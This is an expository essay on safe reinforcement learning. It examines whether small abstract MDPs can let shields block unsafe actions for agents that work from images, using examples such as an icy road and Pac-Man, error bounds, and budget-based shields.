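# Whether a small abstract MDP can capture safety when an agent perceives images

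## The assumption and where it came from

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns a task by trial and error. At each step the agent chooses an action, the environment changes in response, and the agent receives an observation and a numerical reward. Over many attempts it works towards a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible. The method is hard to use where mistakes have serious consequences, because the agent has to make some of those mistakes to learn. Penalizing harmful actions does not fully solve this problem. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that even a trained agent acting on its best knowledge is not guaranteed to avoid such actions.

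A shield blocks actions that are too risky while an agent runs. It identifies them using a model of the environment and a formal statement of what must never happen. Its guarantee is only as good as the model. Nobody can write down a complete model of a city street, so shields usually use a much smaller model that keeps only what matters for safety. Tappler, Pranger and colleagues conjectured in *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) that such a model can stay small even when the agent works from high-resolution images.

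### States, policies and pixels

The usual mathematical model of an agent's environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a finite set of states, an initial state, a finite set of actions, and a transition function P, where P(s, a) is the probability distribution over next states when the agent takes action a in state s. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone moving between grid cells in a south-west wind. If the drone flies north from a cell near a building, it reaches the next cell with probability p, and with probability 1 − p the wind pushes it diagonally into the building. A policy assigns each state either an action or a probability distribution over the available actions.

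When there are few states, an agent can keep a table that estimates the future reward for each pair of state and action. Images produce too many states for such a table. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) replaced the table with a neural network that took its input from the screen of an Atari game, and reinforcement learning with such networks is now called deep reinforcement learning. A raw Atari frame measures 210 by 160 pixels. The program converted each frame to greyscale, shrank it, cropped it to 84 by 84, and gave the network the last four frames together. Even after this reduction, the network received 4 × 84 × 84 = 28,224 numbers for every decision. A single colour frame at 1920 by 1080 holds about 6.2 million numbers.

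The agent receives four frames because a single frame does not show velocity. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a still picture shows where a ball is but not which way it is going, so two situations with different futures can look identical. This is a simple case of partial observability, in which the current observation does not determine the state. Stacking frames recovers motion, but not an object that left the screen a minute ago or one that is hidden behind another.

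### How a shield decides

A shield needs a safety specification, a formal statement of what must never happen. The running example here is "never enter a pit". In linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, this is written G(¬pit), where G means "at every step" and ¬ means "not". Specifications can also involve timing. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a valve that, once open, must stay open for at least three seconds. Both are safety specifications because any violation happens at a definite moment and nothing that happens afterward can undo it.

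Given an MDP and a specification, the shield computes a safety value for each action in each state: the highest probability of staying safe for a given number of steps after taking that action. The number of steps is the horizon, h. Write η(s, h) for the highest probability, over all policies, of avoiding every pit for h steps from state s. Then

$$val(s,a,h)=\sum_{s'}P(s,a)(s')\cdot\eta(s',h-1)$$

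The sum weights the best safety prospects from each possible next state s′ by that state's probability. The safety value is therefore calculated as if the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards, so an action scores badly only if it creates a danger that the agent can no longer undo by acting carefully.

Tappler and colleagues block action a in state s exactly when

$$val(s,a,h)<\lambda\cdot\max_{a'}val(s,a',h)$$

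where λ is a fraction between 0 and 1. In their experiments λ was 0.95 and h was 2. Suppose that a tile has a pit on its right, that stepping up from it carries a 10% chance of sliding into the pit, and that the other two moves are harmless. The safety values are 0 for right, 0.9 for up, and 1 for left and down. The bar stands at 0.95, so the shield blocks right and up. Now suppose that the agent has slid into a corner where the best move offers only a 0.6 chance of staying safe. The bar drops to 0.57 and that move stays available.

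The relative bar comes from *Shielded Decision-Making in MDPs* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018), which uses δ where the later paper has λ. They made the bar relative because some states are dangerous whatever the agent does, and a fixed limit could block every action there. However, the relative rule does not limit total risk. Könighofer and colleagues show that risk can accumulate even under a fixed limit if the shield judges each step afresh. In their example, an action carries a 10% risk and the specification tolerates 10% over four steps. The shield permits the action every time because perfect caution afterwards would still meet the specification. An agent that takes the action four times in a row comes to harm with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, about 34%. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) proved that some such trade-off is unavoidable,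 because in general no shield can both keep the overall probability of harm below a chosen level and leave every policy that already meets that level unchanged. So even with a perfect model, a promise of "95% safe" from a shield of the 2022 kind applies only to single decisions, relative to the best alternative.

The horizon is also a compromise. Over an unlimited future, a rare accident often becomes certain to happen, and errors in the model accumulate, so probabilistic shields commonly look only a fixed number of steps ahead. If the horizon is too short, though, a shield can miss danger until it is too late to avoid it. Jansen and colleagues shielded an agent in the arcade game Pac-Man with a horizon of ten steps, and found that with three or four ghosts in the maze, this was too short to stop them from encircling the agent before it could finish the game.

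A program computes the safety values by working backwards from the unsafe states, one step of the horizon at a time, and the computation time grows in proportion to the number of states. This takes almost no time for an MDP with a few hundred states, but it is infeasible for one with a state for every possible screen of an Atari game.

### Different inputs for the agent and the shield

The blocking rule does not depend on what the agent perceives. The shield needs the current state of its own model, but that model can describe the world differently from the agent's input. Tappler and colleagues connect the two descriptions with an observation map, Z, which turns a full state into an abstract observation. In their gridworlds (mazes of square tiles, some of them slippery), the agent received its coordinates. Z replaced these with the tile's terrain and a list of the neighbouring tiles that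 hold pits. At coordinates (1, 0) in one maze, the abstract observation was "terrain c, pit on the right". Tiles at opposite ends of the maze could share the same abstract observation, and four neighbours allow only sixteen patterns of pits, however large the maze.

At each step, Z supplies the label of the new situation, the shield's model moves to the successor state with that label, and the shield looks up which actions that state permits. The agent can then use any method to choose among those actions. The shield would work the same way whether that method used a table or a network with 28,224 inputs.

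Agents and their shields have received different inputs almost since shielding began. Alshiekh and colleagues tested a shield on Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine collects divers and must surface for oxygen. The agent received only colour images of the screen, while the shield received the submarine's depth, its oxygen level and the number of divers on board. The shield enforced two rules: surface before the oxygen runs out, and do not surface with plenty of oxygen and no divers. The shielded agent broke neither rule and scored about as well as an unshielded one.

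The Seaquest experiment is good evidence that a shield with a handful of inputs can supervise an agent that works from pixels. But the shield's inputs, such as depth and oxygen, came as numbers from the game simulator's internal state, so the experiment provides no evidence that they can be recovered from the pixels. A robot with a camera would have to recover such inputs from its images, because it has no simulator to consult.

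### The abstraction as something given

In the early work, the small model is an assumption. Alshiekh and colleagues state that their method requires an environment that can be modelled as an MDP and an existing abstraction of that MDP. The abstraction is a finite automaton, a diagram of states and transitions without probabilities, that describes which sequences of actions and labels the environment can produce. It has to allow for everything the real environment might do.

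In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, an agent has to learn to run a hot-water tank cheaply without knowing how the heater's energy use depends on the water level. The abstraction leaves out energy use. It specifies that the tank holds 100 litres, that at most 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and that at most 1 litre a second flows out. The synthesis algorithm combined these limits with a rule that the valve must keep each setting for three seconds. It calculated that the valve must stay shut above 93 litres, since 6 more litres could arrive before it may close again. To find this, the algorithm solved a game with 602 states. Alshiekh and colleagues concluded that, in general, the computation needed to build a shield depends on the specification and the abstraction, and not on parts of the environment that are irrelevant to safety. They also conceded that their method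 needs some approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when, and argued that no method could do without one.

Jansen and colleagues added probabilities and introduced the term "safety-relevant MDP". For Pac-Man, this model contains the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts and whose turn it is to move. It omits the dots that Pac-Man eats, which affect the score but not whether he gets caught. Omitting them makes the model much smaller, because each dot is either present or eaten and so doubles the number of states. For one maze, they estimated that the full MDP has roughly 10⁵⁰ states and the safety-relevant one roughly 10¹². The smaller model was still far too large to analyse all at once, so they analysed many separate pieces of about a million states each. They estimated the ghosts' behaviour from observation, but people supplied the layout of the maze and decided to include positions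 and leave out the dots.

Tappler and colleagues partly relaxed the assumption. Their program learned the states and transition probabilities of the abstract MDP from the agent's recorded experience, so nobody had to write the model by hand. They still assumed that someone provides the observation map Z, which embodies the judgement about what is relevant to safety. That left only one function to provide instead of a whole model, though the function is arguably the harder part when the input is an image.

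More recent work stays close to this position. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes knowledge of the safety dynamics as a strong assumption that most shielding methods make, and *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that it seldom holds in practice. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) estimate the transition probabilities while the agent trains, but assume that the states and the possible transitions between them are known. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), who also co-authored the 2022 paper, released a software library in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that makes shields much easier to attach to standard training code. The library automatically generates the abstract model for a family of gridworlds that comes with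 it, but users who bring their own environment still have to write the model and a function that translates the agent's observations into the model's states.

### The conjecture and its four parts

The conjecture appears in two sentences in the conclusion of Tappler and colleagues' December 2022 paper. For future work, they planned to combine deep reinforcement learning with their method of learning MDPs. Their "intuition" was that one can "generally represent safety-relevant environmental features concisely with an MDP over abstract observations", and they expected this to hold even for an agent that processes high-resolution images. Their experiments used 24 gridworlds and no images, and the agent read its coordinates from the environment. The paper does not prove the conjecture or define "concisely".

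There is still a decent argument for the intuition. The size of an image has little to do with the number of distinct dangers in a scene. Doubling a picture's height and width quadruples the pixels without adding any pits to the scene. If risk depends on a few facts about the scene, a sharper camera doesn't increase their number. But this argument concerns the world, while a shield in operation has only its sensor data. In the 2022 paper, Z takes the state as its input, so an image must first be interpreted to identify the state. Under partial observability, even a perfect interpretation may not determine the state.

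The conjecture therefore packs together several claims that can be true or false separately.

One assumption is that an abstraction that preserves safety exists. The full MDP trivially meets this condition, so the assumption is only substantive for an abstraction that merges many situations. Merging can cause aliasing, where situations with different risks share one abstract state. For example, if Z recorded neighbouring pits but not the terrain, a dry tile and an icy tile beside a pit could share an abstract state, and they would then have the same safety value.

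Another part of the assumption is that the abstraction is small. A model can be too small to be useful. The learning procedure of Tappler and colleagues starts from a model with a single state to which every action returns, and the shield built on it permits everything. The model has to be large enough to tell dangerous situations from harmless ones, and the Pac-Man figures suggest that such a model may not be very small once several moving things share a space.

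Another claim is that a program can read the abstract state from images. In Seaquest, the simulator did this. Könighofer and colleagues, who include three of the 2022 authors, say that a shield can keep an agent out of a state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. An error in reading the image puts the shield in the wrong state of its model, where it may permit an action it should block.

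The last claim is that the abstraction can be learned. How hard this is depends on what the learner starts with. The easiest case is estimating probabilities between known states. Finding the states from sequences of labels, as in the 2022 paper, is harder, and finding the labels in raw images is harder still. All three need data about danger, which an agent without a prior model gets partly by encountering danger. Tappler and colleagues acknowledge that their agent has to experience some safety violations before the shield can prevent others.

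## When an abstract MDP preserves safety

A shield takes its safety values from the abstract MDP, so these values are right only if all the situations that share an abstract state carry the same risks. An exact condition for this has existed since the 1990s. Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, divide the states of an MDP into blocks and call the division homogeneous if, for every action, all states in a block have the same probability of moving to each block. For any two states p and q in one block, any action a and any block C,

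$$\sum_{r\in C}P(p,a)(r)=\sum_{r\in C}P(q,a)(r)$$

The two states may lead to different individual states, as long as their total probabilities of moving to each block agree. Each block can then become a single state of a smaller MDP, the quotient MDP. That state's transition probabilities can come from any member of the block, because these totals are the same for all members.

A homogeneous division is a bisimulation if all the states in each block have the same labels. Kim Larsen and Arne Skou introduced probabilistic bisimulation in 1991. In 2003, Givan, Dean and Matthew Greig compared several notions of equivalent states in MDPs and judged bisimulation the most suitable.

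The labels are the conditions that the safety specification refers to. "Never enter a pit" needs only two labels, "pit" and "no pit". A timing rule also needs memory, such as a count of the seconds since a valve opened, but the shield can keep that count itself as long as the abstract states have the right labels.

Bisimulation preserves risk at every horizon h, in that two situations in the same block have the same highest probability of staying safe for h steps. They have the same label, so either both are already unsafe or neither is. A given action also gives both the same probability of moving to each block, so the same reasoning applies at the next step.

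Dean and Givan also give a procedure for finding the smallest such quotient. It starts from a rough initial division of the states, finds a block whose states differ in their probability of reaching some block, and splits it into groups with equal probabilities. It repeats this until no block needs splitting. They prove that every initial division has exactly one coarsest homogeneous refinement and that the procedure finds it. In one example, three yes-or-no variables A, B and C produce eight states, and the agent earns a reward when A is true. The procedure starts with two blocks, A and not-A, then splits not-A by the value of B, because B affects the chance that A becomes true. C affects neither A nor B, so the procedure makes no further splits and ends with three blocks.

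The smallest exact abstraction under bisimulation is thus well defined, but computing it requires the transition probabilities of the full model, which nobody has for a camera's images. Some researchers still use bisimulation as a training objective for neural networks.

### Why safety can need fewer distinctions than reward

The initial division of states determines what the quotient has to preserve. It only has to separate unsafe states from the rest to preserve safety, rather than separate all states with different rewards, as it must to preserve reward.

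The dots in Pac-Man matter only for reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) gives another example of such a detail, in which a self-driving taxi earns a reward the first time it visits each pick-up point. A model must record which points the taxi has already visited to predict its reward, but not to predict collisions.

If entering an unsafe state changes the reward, as when a crash carries a penalty, the safety quotient is never larger than the reward quotient. Any division that separates different rewards then also separates safe from unsafe states, so it meets the requirements for safety, and the coarsest division for safety is at least as coarse. This argument fails if the reward ignores crashes. For example, a model built to predict a taxi's earnings could omit the brakes if accidents cost the taxi nothing.

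A detail that matters for reward can also affect safety through the dynamics. For example, a van that has not delivered its parcels is heavier and needs more distance to stop, so delivery status affects the risk of collision even though it seems irrelevant. The splitting procedure would find this dependence automatically, but a person writing the observation map by hand would have to think of it.

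A shield with a short horizon can work with even fewer distinctions between states. After each round of splitting, states in the same block have the same risk for one more step, so a shield that looks h steps ahead needs only h rounds.

### An icy road

Suppose a car follows a lorry, and its abstract MDP has three states: far, near and crash. The car can go or brake. The road is either dry or icy for the whole trip, but the observation map does not indicate which.

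| State | Action | Dry road | Icy road |
|---|---|---|---|
| far | go | far 0.7, near 0.3 | far 0.7, near 0.3 |
| far | brake | far 1 | far 1 |
| near | go | near 0.6, crash 0.4 | near 0.2, crash 0.8 |
| near | brake | far 1 | far 0.5, crash 0.5 |

Suppose the shield uses the rule of Tappler and colleagues with h = 2 and λ = 0.95. On a dry road, going from far has a safety value of 1 because the car can still brake if it ends up near. On ice, braking from near succeeds only half the time, so going from far has a safety value of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. Braking from far has a safety value of 1, so the threshold is 0.95 and the shield should block going.

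Suppose someone estimates the model from recorded trips in which 10% of the visits to near happened on ice. Braking from near appears to succeed with probability 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. The safety value of going from far becomes 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.985, and the shield allows that action on every road.

The shield makes its wrong decision in far, although the aliasing that matters is in near. In near, it correctly blocks going and permits braking, with or without ice. In far, the one-step probabilities are identical on both roads, so comparing only the immediate effects of actions there would not reveal the error, even though far is the last place where the car can avoid the danger.

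### Averaging, assuming the worst and splitting

The averaged model is unsound, meaning that its safety estimates do not hold in the real environment. Under this model, an agent that goes whenever it is far and brakes whenever it is near has a 90% chance of avoiding a crash for ten steps. On ice, its true chance is 29%. The average also changes with how the data were collected. If ice accounted for more than a third of the visits to near, the same calculation would give a safety value below 0.95, and the shield would block going in every state. A shield built from winter data would therefore differ from one built from summer data, even though neither road had changed.

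This kind of averaging is common. To model the ghosts in Pac-Man, Jansen and colleagues divided the maze into zones relative to each ghost, such as near or far and north or south. They counted how often the ghost made each move while the player was in each zone, pooling all positions within a zone. They explicitly assume that a ghost behaves similarly wherever the player is within a zone. This is a reasonable way to get a usable model from limited data, but the model leaves out any differences within a zone.

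A cautious designer could keep the three states and assume ice at all times. Braking from near then succeeds with probability 0.5, and the safety value of going from far is 0.85, so the shield blocks that action. This shield is sound on both kinds of road, but it is conservative, meaning that it blocks actions that are safe enough. The restriction is especially severe here because going is the only way out of far, so the shield would never let the car move closer, even without ice. Less crude versions of this approach replace the single MDP with a set of possible ones. *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes* did this in the 1990s. When its blocks group states that behave only approximately alike, they define a family of MDPs over the same blocks.

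The remaining option is to split states. Starting from the blocks "crash" and "no crash", Dean and Givan's procedure first separates near-dry from near-ice and both from far, since their chances of crashing in the next step differ. In the second round it also splits far, because going from far leads to near-dry on one road and near-ice on the other. The result has five states: far-dry, far-ice, near-dry, near-ice and crash. The shield now correctly permits going from far-dry and blocks it from far-ice.

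The state far needs to be split only because the ice lasts for the whole trip. If every approach to the lorry had an independent 10% chance of meeting a patch of ice, all situations in far would carry the same risk, so four states would be enough and 0.985 would be the correct safety value. The number of states an abstraction needs therefore depends partly on how long hidden conditions persist.

Five states are still very few, which supports the intuition of Tappler and colleagues. The harder requirement is that the observation map must now identify ice while the car is still far away. If the camera cannot detect ice at that distance, the shield cannot use the five-state model, even though the model exists.

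Bisimulation is a stricter condition than a shield needs. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) compares different ways of grouping states. For a shield, one could merge states that have the same blocked actions. On the icy road, near-dry and near-ice meet that condition, so the finished lookup table can treat them as one state. But the calculation for far has to keep them separate, so they can be merged only after someone has built and analysed the finer model.

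### How small errors add up

Exact agreement is rare outside toy examples. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, point out that exact abstractions do not reduce the number of states in environments where no two situations are exactly alike. Roads have many degrees of slipperiness, and a strict bisimulation could need a separate state for each. A practical abstraction has to merge situations whose risks are only similar, and the question is how much this distorts the safety values.

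Total variation distance is the natural measure of the error. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event, or equivalently, half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they assign to each outcome. Suppose that in every real situation and for every action, the model's distribution over the next abstract state is within distance ε of the true one. Let D(h) be the largest possible gap between the model's h-step safety probability and the true one. If the labels are correct, D(0) = 0.

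Adding a step adds error in two ways. The model may give the wrong probabilities for the next abstract state, which shifts the result by at most ε because all safety probabilities lie between 0 and 1. The safety probabilities of the next states may also be wrong already, by at most D(h − 1). Choosing the best action adds no further error: if each number in a list changes by at most some amount, the largest number changes by at most that amount too. So

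$$D(h)\le\varepsilon+D(h-1)\quad\text{and therefore}\quad D(h)\le h\,\varepsilon$$

With a per-step error of 0.01, a two-step safety value is off by at most 0.02 and a ten-step value by at most 0.1. At a hundred steps the bound reaches 1 and is uninformative. The error can come close to the ten-step bound. If the model omits a 1% chance of crashing at every step, its ten-step safety probability is 1, while the true figure is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904.

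When the errors are confined to a few states, the bound can be much larger than the actual error. The averaged model of the road gives braking from the near state a 5% chance of crashing, compared with 50% on ice, so ε is 0.45 and the two-step bound is 0.9. The actual error in the safety value of going from the far state is 0.985 − 0.85 = 0.135, which is the 0.45 error in the near state multiplied by the 0.3 chance of getting there.

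A designer who knows ε can compensate by raising the shield's threshold. Suppose the best action has a safety value of 1, and the shield should allow another action only if its true safety value is at least 0.95. With ε = 0.01 and a horizon of two, the shield can require a computed value of 0.97. With a horizon of ten, it would have to require 1.05, which no action can reach.

ε can be large even when the error in each probability is small. A model with a thousand possible next states could get each probability wrong by 0.001 and still misjudge the chance of danger by 0.5. For this reason, Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes*, argue for measuring error by the sum of the differences, which is twice the total variation distance, rather than by the largest single difference. They also prove that finding the smallest approximately equivalent MDP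 is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm for the general problem exists unless P = NP. A small approximate model may therefore exist but be hard to find, even for someone who has the full model.

### A shield with a budget for risk

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Edwin Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, May 2026) gives the most complete treatment of these questions. It uses robust MDPs, in which each action has a set of possible distributions over next states. The main example is an interval MDP, where each transition probability lies in a known range. The shield must keep the agent safe even if an imaginary adversary picks the worst distribution from the set at every step.

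Their definition of an abstraction extends bisimulation to this setting. States that share an abstract state must have the same label and the same available actions. For each action, they must also have the same set of possible distributions over abstract states. The full environment may have infinitely many states, but the abstract model must be finite.

The shield keeps the probability of ever violating the specification, starting from the initial state, at or below a limit p. It tracks a violation budget that starts at p. When the agent chooses an action, it also assigns a budget to each possible next state. Each budget must be at least the lowest violation risk achievable from that state. The shield permits the action only if the worst-case expected budget after the step does not exceed the current budget. If the agent chooses at random between actions, this condition applies to the average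 over those actions.

On the icy road with the five-state model, let the risk budget p be 0.2. Going from far-ice leads to near-ice with probability 0.3, and even braking there crashes half the time, so one attempt uses at least 0.15 of the 0.2 budget. The shield permits it. If the car is still far afterwards, at most 0.05 / 0.7, or about 0.07, is left. That is too little for a certain second attempt, but the shield would accept a random choice that goes a little under half the time. A shield of the 2022 kind with λ = 0.8 would allow going every time, because the 0.85 probability of staying safe is above the threshold, and an agent that kept trying would eventually crash.

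Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if the observation map meets the conditions for an abstraction, every policy that obeys their shield keeps the probability of a violation in the full environment at or below p. They also prove that an agent that has obeyed the shield so far always has a permitted way to continue. This is the strongest support so far for the first part of the conjecture, that a finite model can carry a safety guarantee over to a much larger environment. However, the theorem assumes such a map and does not show how to find one. It also assumes that the shield receives the correct abstract state at every step, so it does not cover mistakes in reading an image.

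A second result is that for every policy that is safe in the full environment, some policy that obeys the shield earns almost as much reward. This result also requires the environment to be "conditionally deterministic", meaning that each sequence of abstract states and actions corresponds to at most one sequence of full states.

A variation on the icy road shows why the condition matters. Let p be 0.1, and suppose that on half of all trips, at random, a passenger is waiting further along the road. The abstract model omits passengers because they do not affect crashes. A policy that makes one attempt to go when a passenger is waiting, and otherwise stays put, has a total risk of 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075, which is within the limit. But the shield's budget is the same whether or not a passenger is waiting, and an attempt has a risk of 0.15. The shield therefore blocks a policy that is safe overall,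 because the abstract state does not include whether a passenger is waiting.

For an agent that works from images, this condition will almost always fail, because clouds, shadows and passers-by vary at random and countless image sequences correspond to each abstract history. The soundness result still holds, but the guarantee about reward does not. The reward guarantee also does not cover all of the paper's experiments. In one version of a media-streaming task, the agent fills a buffer by choosing between a slow and a fast action, and the choice affects a randomly changing danger level. The full state combines the danger level, the buffer level and the time, giving 44,440 states. The buffer matters only for reward, so the abstraction drops it and keeps 2,222 states. But the buffer also changes at random, so the abstract history does not determine it.

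Pac-Man meets the condition when the abstraction drops only the coins, because Pac-Man's path so far determines which coins are left. The maze in these experiments has 28 free cells, so there are up to 2²⁸ (about 268 million) arrangements of coins for each placement of Pac-Man and the single ghost. The abstraction has 4,624 states.

### When the probabilities come from data

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also consider the case in which the abstract states are known but the transition probabilities are not. They sample each action repeatedly in each state and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for every transition, which contains the true probability with a chosen confidence. They choose these confidence levels so that all the intervals are correct at once with 95% probability. The shield guards against the worst probabilities within the intervals, so it keeps the true risk at or below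 p with the same 95% confidence.

The intervals are wide at first. With five states and two actions there are at most 50 transitions, so each interval may fail with probability 0.001. If a car brakes 100 times without crashing, the interval for the crash probability still extends to 7.3%. After 1,000 trials without a crash, it extends to 0.76%. The upper limit never reaches zero, so data alone cannot prove that a transition is impossible. The researchers therefore assume either that they know which transitions exist or that they know a minimum probability for every existing transition.

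These intervals protect against having too few samples, but not against aliasing. Suppose someone uses the three-state map and samples braking from the "near" state 20,000 times, with 10% of the trials on ice. The interval for a crash will run from about 4.5% to 5.5%. The true probability is 0 on dry roads and 50% on ice, so the interval contains neither, and more data would only make it narrower. The theorem does not apply because near-dry and near-ice do not meet the conditions for sharing a state.

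The bound on lost reward contains the same accumulation of error as before. For an agent that discounts future rewards by a factor γ per step, with rewards between −Z and Z, the loss is at most 2Z/(1 − γ) times

$$\gamma^{T}+\frac{T\varepsilon}{\kappa+T\varepsilon}$$

plus terms for errors in the computed risks. T is any number of steps, chosen to make the bound as small as possible. Here ε is the largest distance between the true abstract probabilities and any distribution within the learned ranges, and κ is the margin by which the safest policy beats the required level of safety. Take γ = 0.9, Z = 1 and κ = 0.05, and ignore the other terms. No policy can earn more than 10 in total. An error of 0.001 gives a bound of about 8, which is almost useless, while an error of 0.00001 gives about 0.27. The theorem shows that the loss disappears as the data grows, but the amount of data needed for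 a meaningful figure would be enormous.

In practice the shields did much better than this. The researchers tested two versions each of the media-streaming task, Pac-Man and a gridworld with bombs. They drew between 10 and 20,000 samples per state-action pair and compared their interval-based shields with one that took the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. This point-estimate shield often earned high rewards, but with small and moderate samples it frequently missed the required safety level. The interval-based shields met it throughout, and their rewards approached those of a shield with perfect knowledge as the samples grew. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, small samples gave intervals so wide that no shield could meet the specification.

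The safety measurements are coarse. The researchers based each estimate on 15 episodes and averaged over three training runs. A single failure in 15 episodes gives 93%, which is below the 95% required in ordinary Pac-Man. The point-estimate shield failed repeatedly across tasks, so the evidence against it is still convincing, but for the interval-based shields the proof is much better evidence than the experiment. The method also relies on a simulator that can place the agent in any state and try any action, including dangerous ones.

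### What simple threshold shields lack

Even a perfect abstraction only helps if the shield's rule turns correct safety values into a guarantee. Also in May 2026, Heck and colleagues used a five-state example to prove that no shield, even one that knows the full MDP, can always enforce a limit on risk without interfering with any safe policy. For example, a coin toss might send the agent into one of two rooms, each with a harmless button and a fatal one, with the total risk limited to 50%. A policy that presses the fatal button in only one of the rooms meets the limit, but a policy that presses it in both is always fatal. The shield observes only the room the agent has entered. If it permits the fatal button in both rooms, it fails to enforce the limit. If it blocks the button in either room, it interferes with a safe policy.

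This is compatible with the budget shield, which admits every safe policy when the abstraction keeps all the detail, because the budget shield receives more information. The agent has to divide its budget between the rooms before the coin toss, for example all of it to the left and none to the right. This gives the shield information about what the agent may do in the room it did not enter. The shields of Heck and colleagues receive only the history so far and the current choice.

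Threshold shields compare each action with the best alternative and keep no record of past risks. Heck and colleagues prove that, for some MDPs, these shields fail even the weaker test of intervening once the agent's behaviour no longer fits any safe policy. The shields also sometimes block an agent whose behaviour so far fits only safe policies. A shield can pass the weaker test by keeping a running total of the extra risk the agent has taken and permitting only the safest actions once the total exceeds the allowance.

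In experiments by Heck and colleagues, one threshold shield permitted actions whose risk exceeded the minimum by up to a fixed margin. The 2022 rule works the same way when a completely safe action is available, with a margin of 1 − λ. On a power-management task with a 1% limit on total risk, the threshold shield permitted nearly all of a reward-seeking agent's choices, and the agent reached a bad state with probability 48%. Heck and colleagues also built a shield from recorded behaviour, checking after each addition that the total risk stayed within the limit. This shield held the probability to 1% and still permitted 79% of the agent's choices.

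The form of the threshold also matters. Jansen and colleagues' 2020 rule compares probabilities of harm, whereas the 2022 rule compares probabilities of staying safe. If one action carries no risk, the 2020 rule blocks every action that carries any risk, because any positive risk is larger than every multiple of zero. In a corridor with a pit, Heck and colleagues found that such a rule permitted 2% of the reward-seeking agent's choices, while the shield built from recorded behaviour permitted 20% with a limit of 10%.

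Heck and colleagues leave abstraction to future work. They write that their framework could extend to cases where only a safety-relevant quotient of the full model is known, but that this would require working out carefully how the two relate.

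## Reading known safety features from images

The guarantees described so far assume that the shield always receives the correct abstract state. When the agent uses a camera, a program has to recognize that state from images and will sometimes get it wrong, even when people have already defined the abstract states (for example, "obstacle two metres ahead" or "pit on the right").

### From pixels to allowed actions

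*Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) describes an early system that covers every step from image to action. The agent and an object detector both receive the same greyscale image. For each small patch of the image, the detector computes the probability that an object of a given kind is centred there, and it keeps the local peaks with a probability of at least 0.5. The resulting list of objects and their coordinates serves as the abstract observation. A monitor checks the agent's proposed action against this list. If the action is unsafe, the system replaces it with a random choice from the safe ones.

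The monitor uses formulas that the researchers derived from models of motion and verified with a theorem prover. In the simplest example, a vehicle moves towards a fixed obstacle. It may choose acceleration a only if

$$2B(d-\varepsilon)>v^2+(a+B)(aT^2+2Tv)$$

where d is the measured gap, v the speed, B the strongest possible braking, T the longest time until the next decision, and ε a margin for errors in the measured position. At 10 metres per second, with braking of 5 metres per second squared and a decision every 0.1 seconds, the vehicle may hold its speed only if the gap is more than 11 metres plus ε. It travels 1 metre before the next decision and needs 10 metres to stop.

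The detector only has to find objects that matter for safety. In one game, the agent collects X shapes and must avoid O shapes. The detector locates the agent and the Os, and the agent learns about the Xs on its own from the image. A program generated the detector's training images by pasting the relevant objects onto a background at random positions, so training required only one picture of each object and one background.

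Hunt and colleagues tested the system on this game, a cruise-control task and two navigation tasks. Over at least four runs, the median number of unsafe actions during training was between 3,733 and 13,983 without the monitor, depending on the task, and zero with it. The monitored agent's reward was much higher than the unmonitored agent's in the cruise-control task and about the same in the others.

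The safety proof assumes that the detector locates every relevant object to within a known distance. A margin such as ε can absorb an error of a few pixels, but not a missed object. If an obstacle's peak reaches only 0.49, the obstacle is left off the list and the monitor cannot check it. Hunt and colleagues call their assumptions "mild and reasonable for most practical systems", but their experiments are weak evidence for this one, because their objects have a constant size and the detector trained on the same drawings that appear in the games. A camera on a road records unfamiliar vehicles in changing light.

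Shielding software still leaves this step to the user. In the 2026 library by Pranger and Könighofer, the user's translation function can be a single line if the observation already contains the agent's coordinates. For images, it would have to include a trained detector. The library's gridworlds need no translation function, and they extend MiniGrid, which by default gives agents numerical codes for nearby tiles rather than pixels. The experiments in these gridworlds, where shielded agents learned to cross a slippery cliff and evade a patrolling opponent, therefore test the shield but not image recognition.

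Environments more realistic than these gridworlds contain many details that are irrelevant to safety. Pranger and Könighofer write that removing these details while preserving the guarantees takes "considerable expertise in symbolic modeling", which many reinforcement learning practitioners lack.

### What an accuracy figure leaves out

Suppose a classifier assigns the correct abstract state to 99% of images, and its errors are independent from one frame to the next. The chance of at least one error in 100 frames is

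$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.63$$

At ten frames per second, keeping the chance of any error below 1% over ten seconds (100 frames) would take 99.99% accuracy per frame. Over an hour, it would take an error rate of about one in 3.6 million frames.

Most of these errors are harmless. An error is dangerous only if the agent takes an action that the wrong abstract state permits but the true state would block. Mistaking a safe tile for a pit usually just makes the agent take a detour, while mistaking a pit for a safe tile can be fatal. Accuracy counts both errors equally, and it also depends on how common each situation is. If pits appear in 1% of images, a classifier that always answers "no pit" is 99% accurate.

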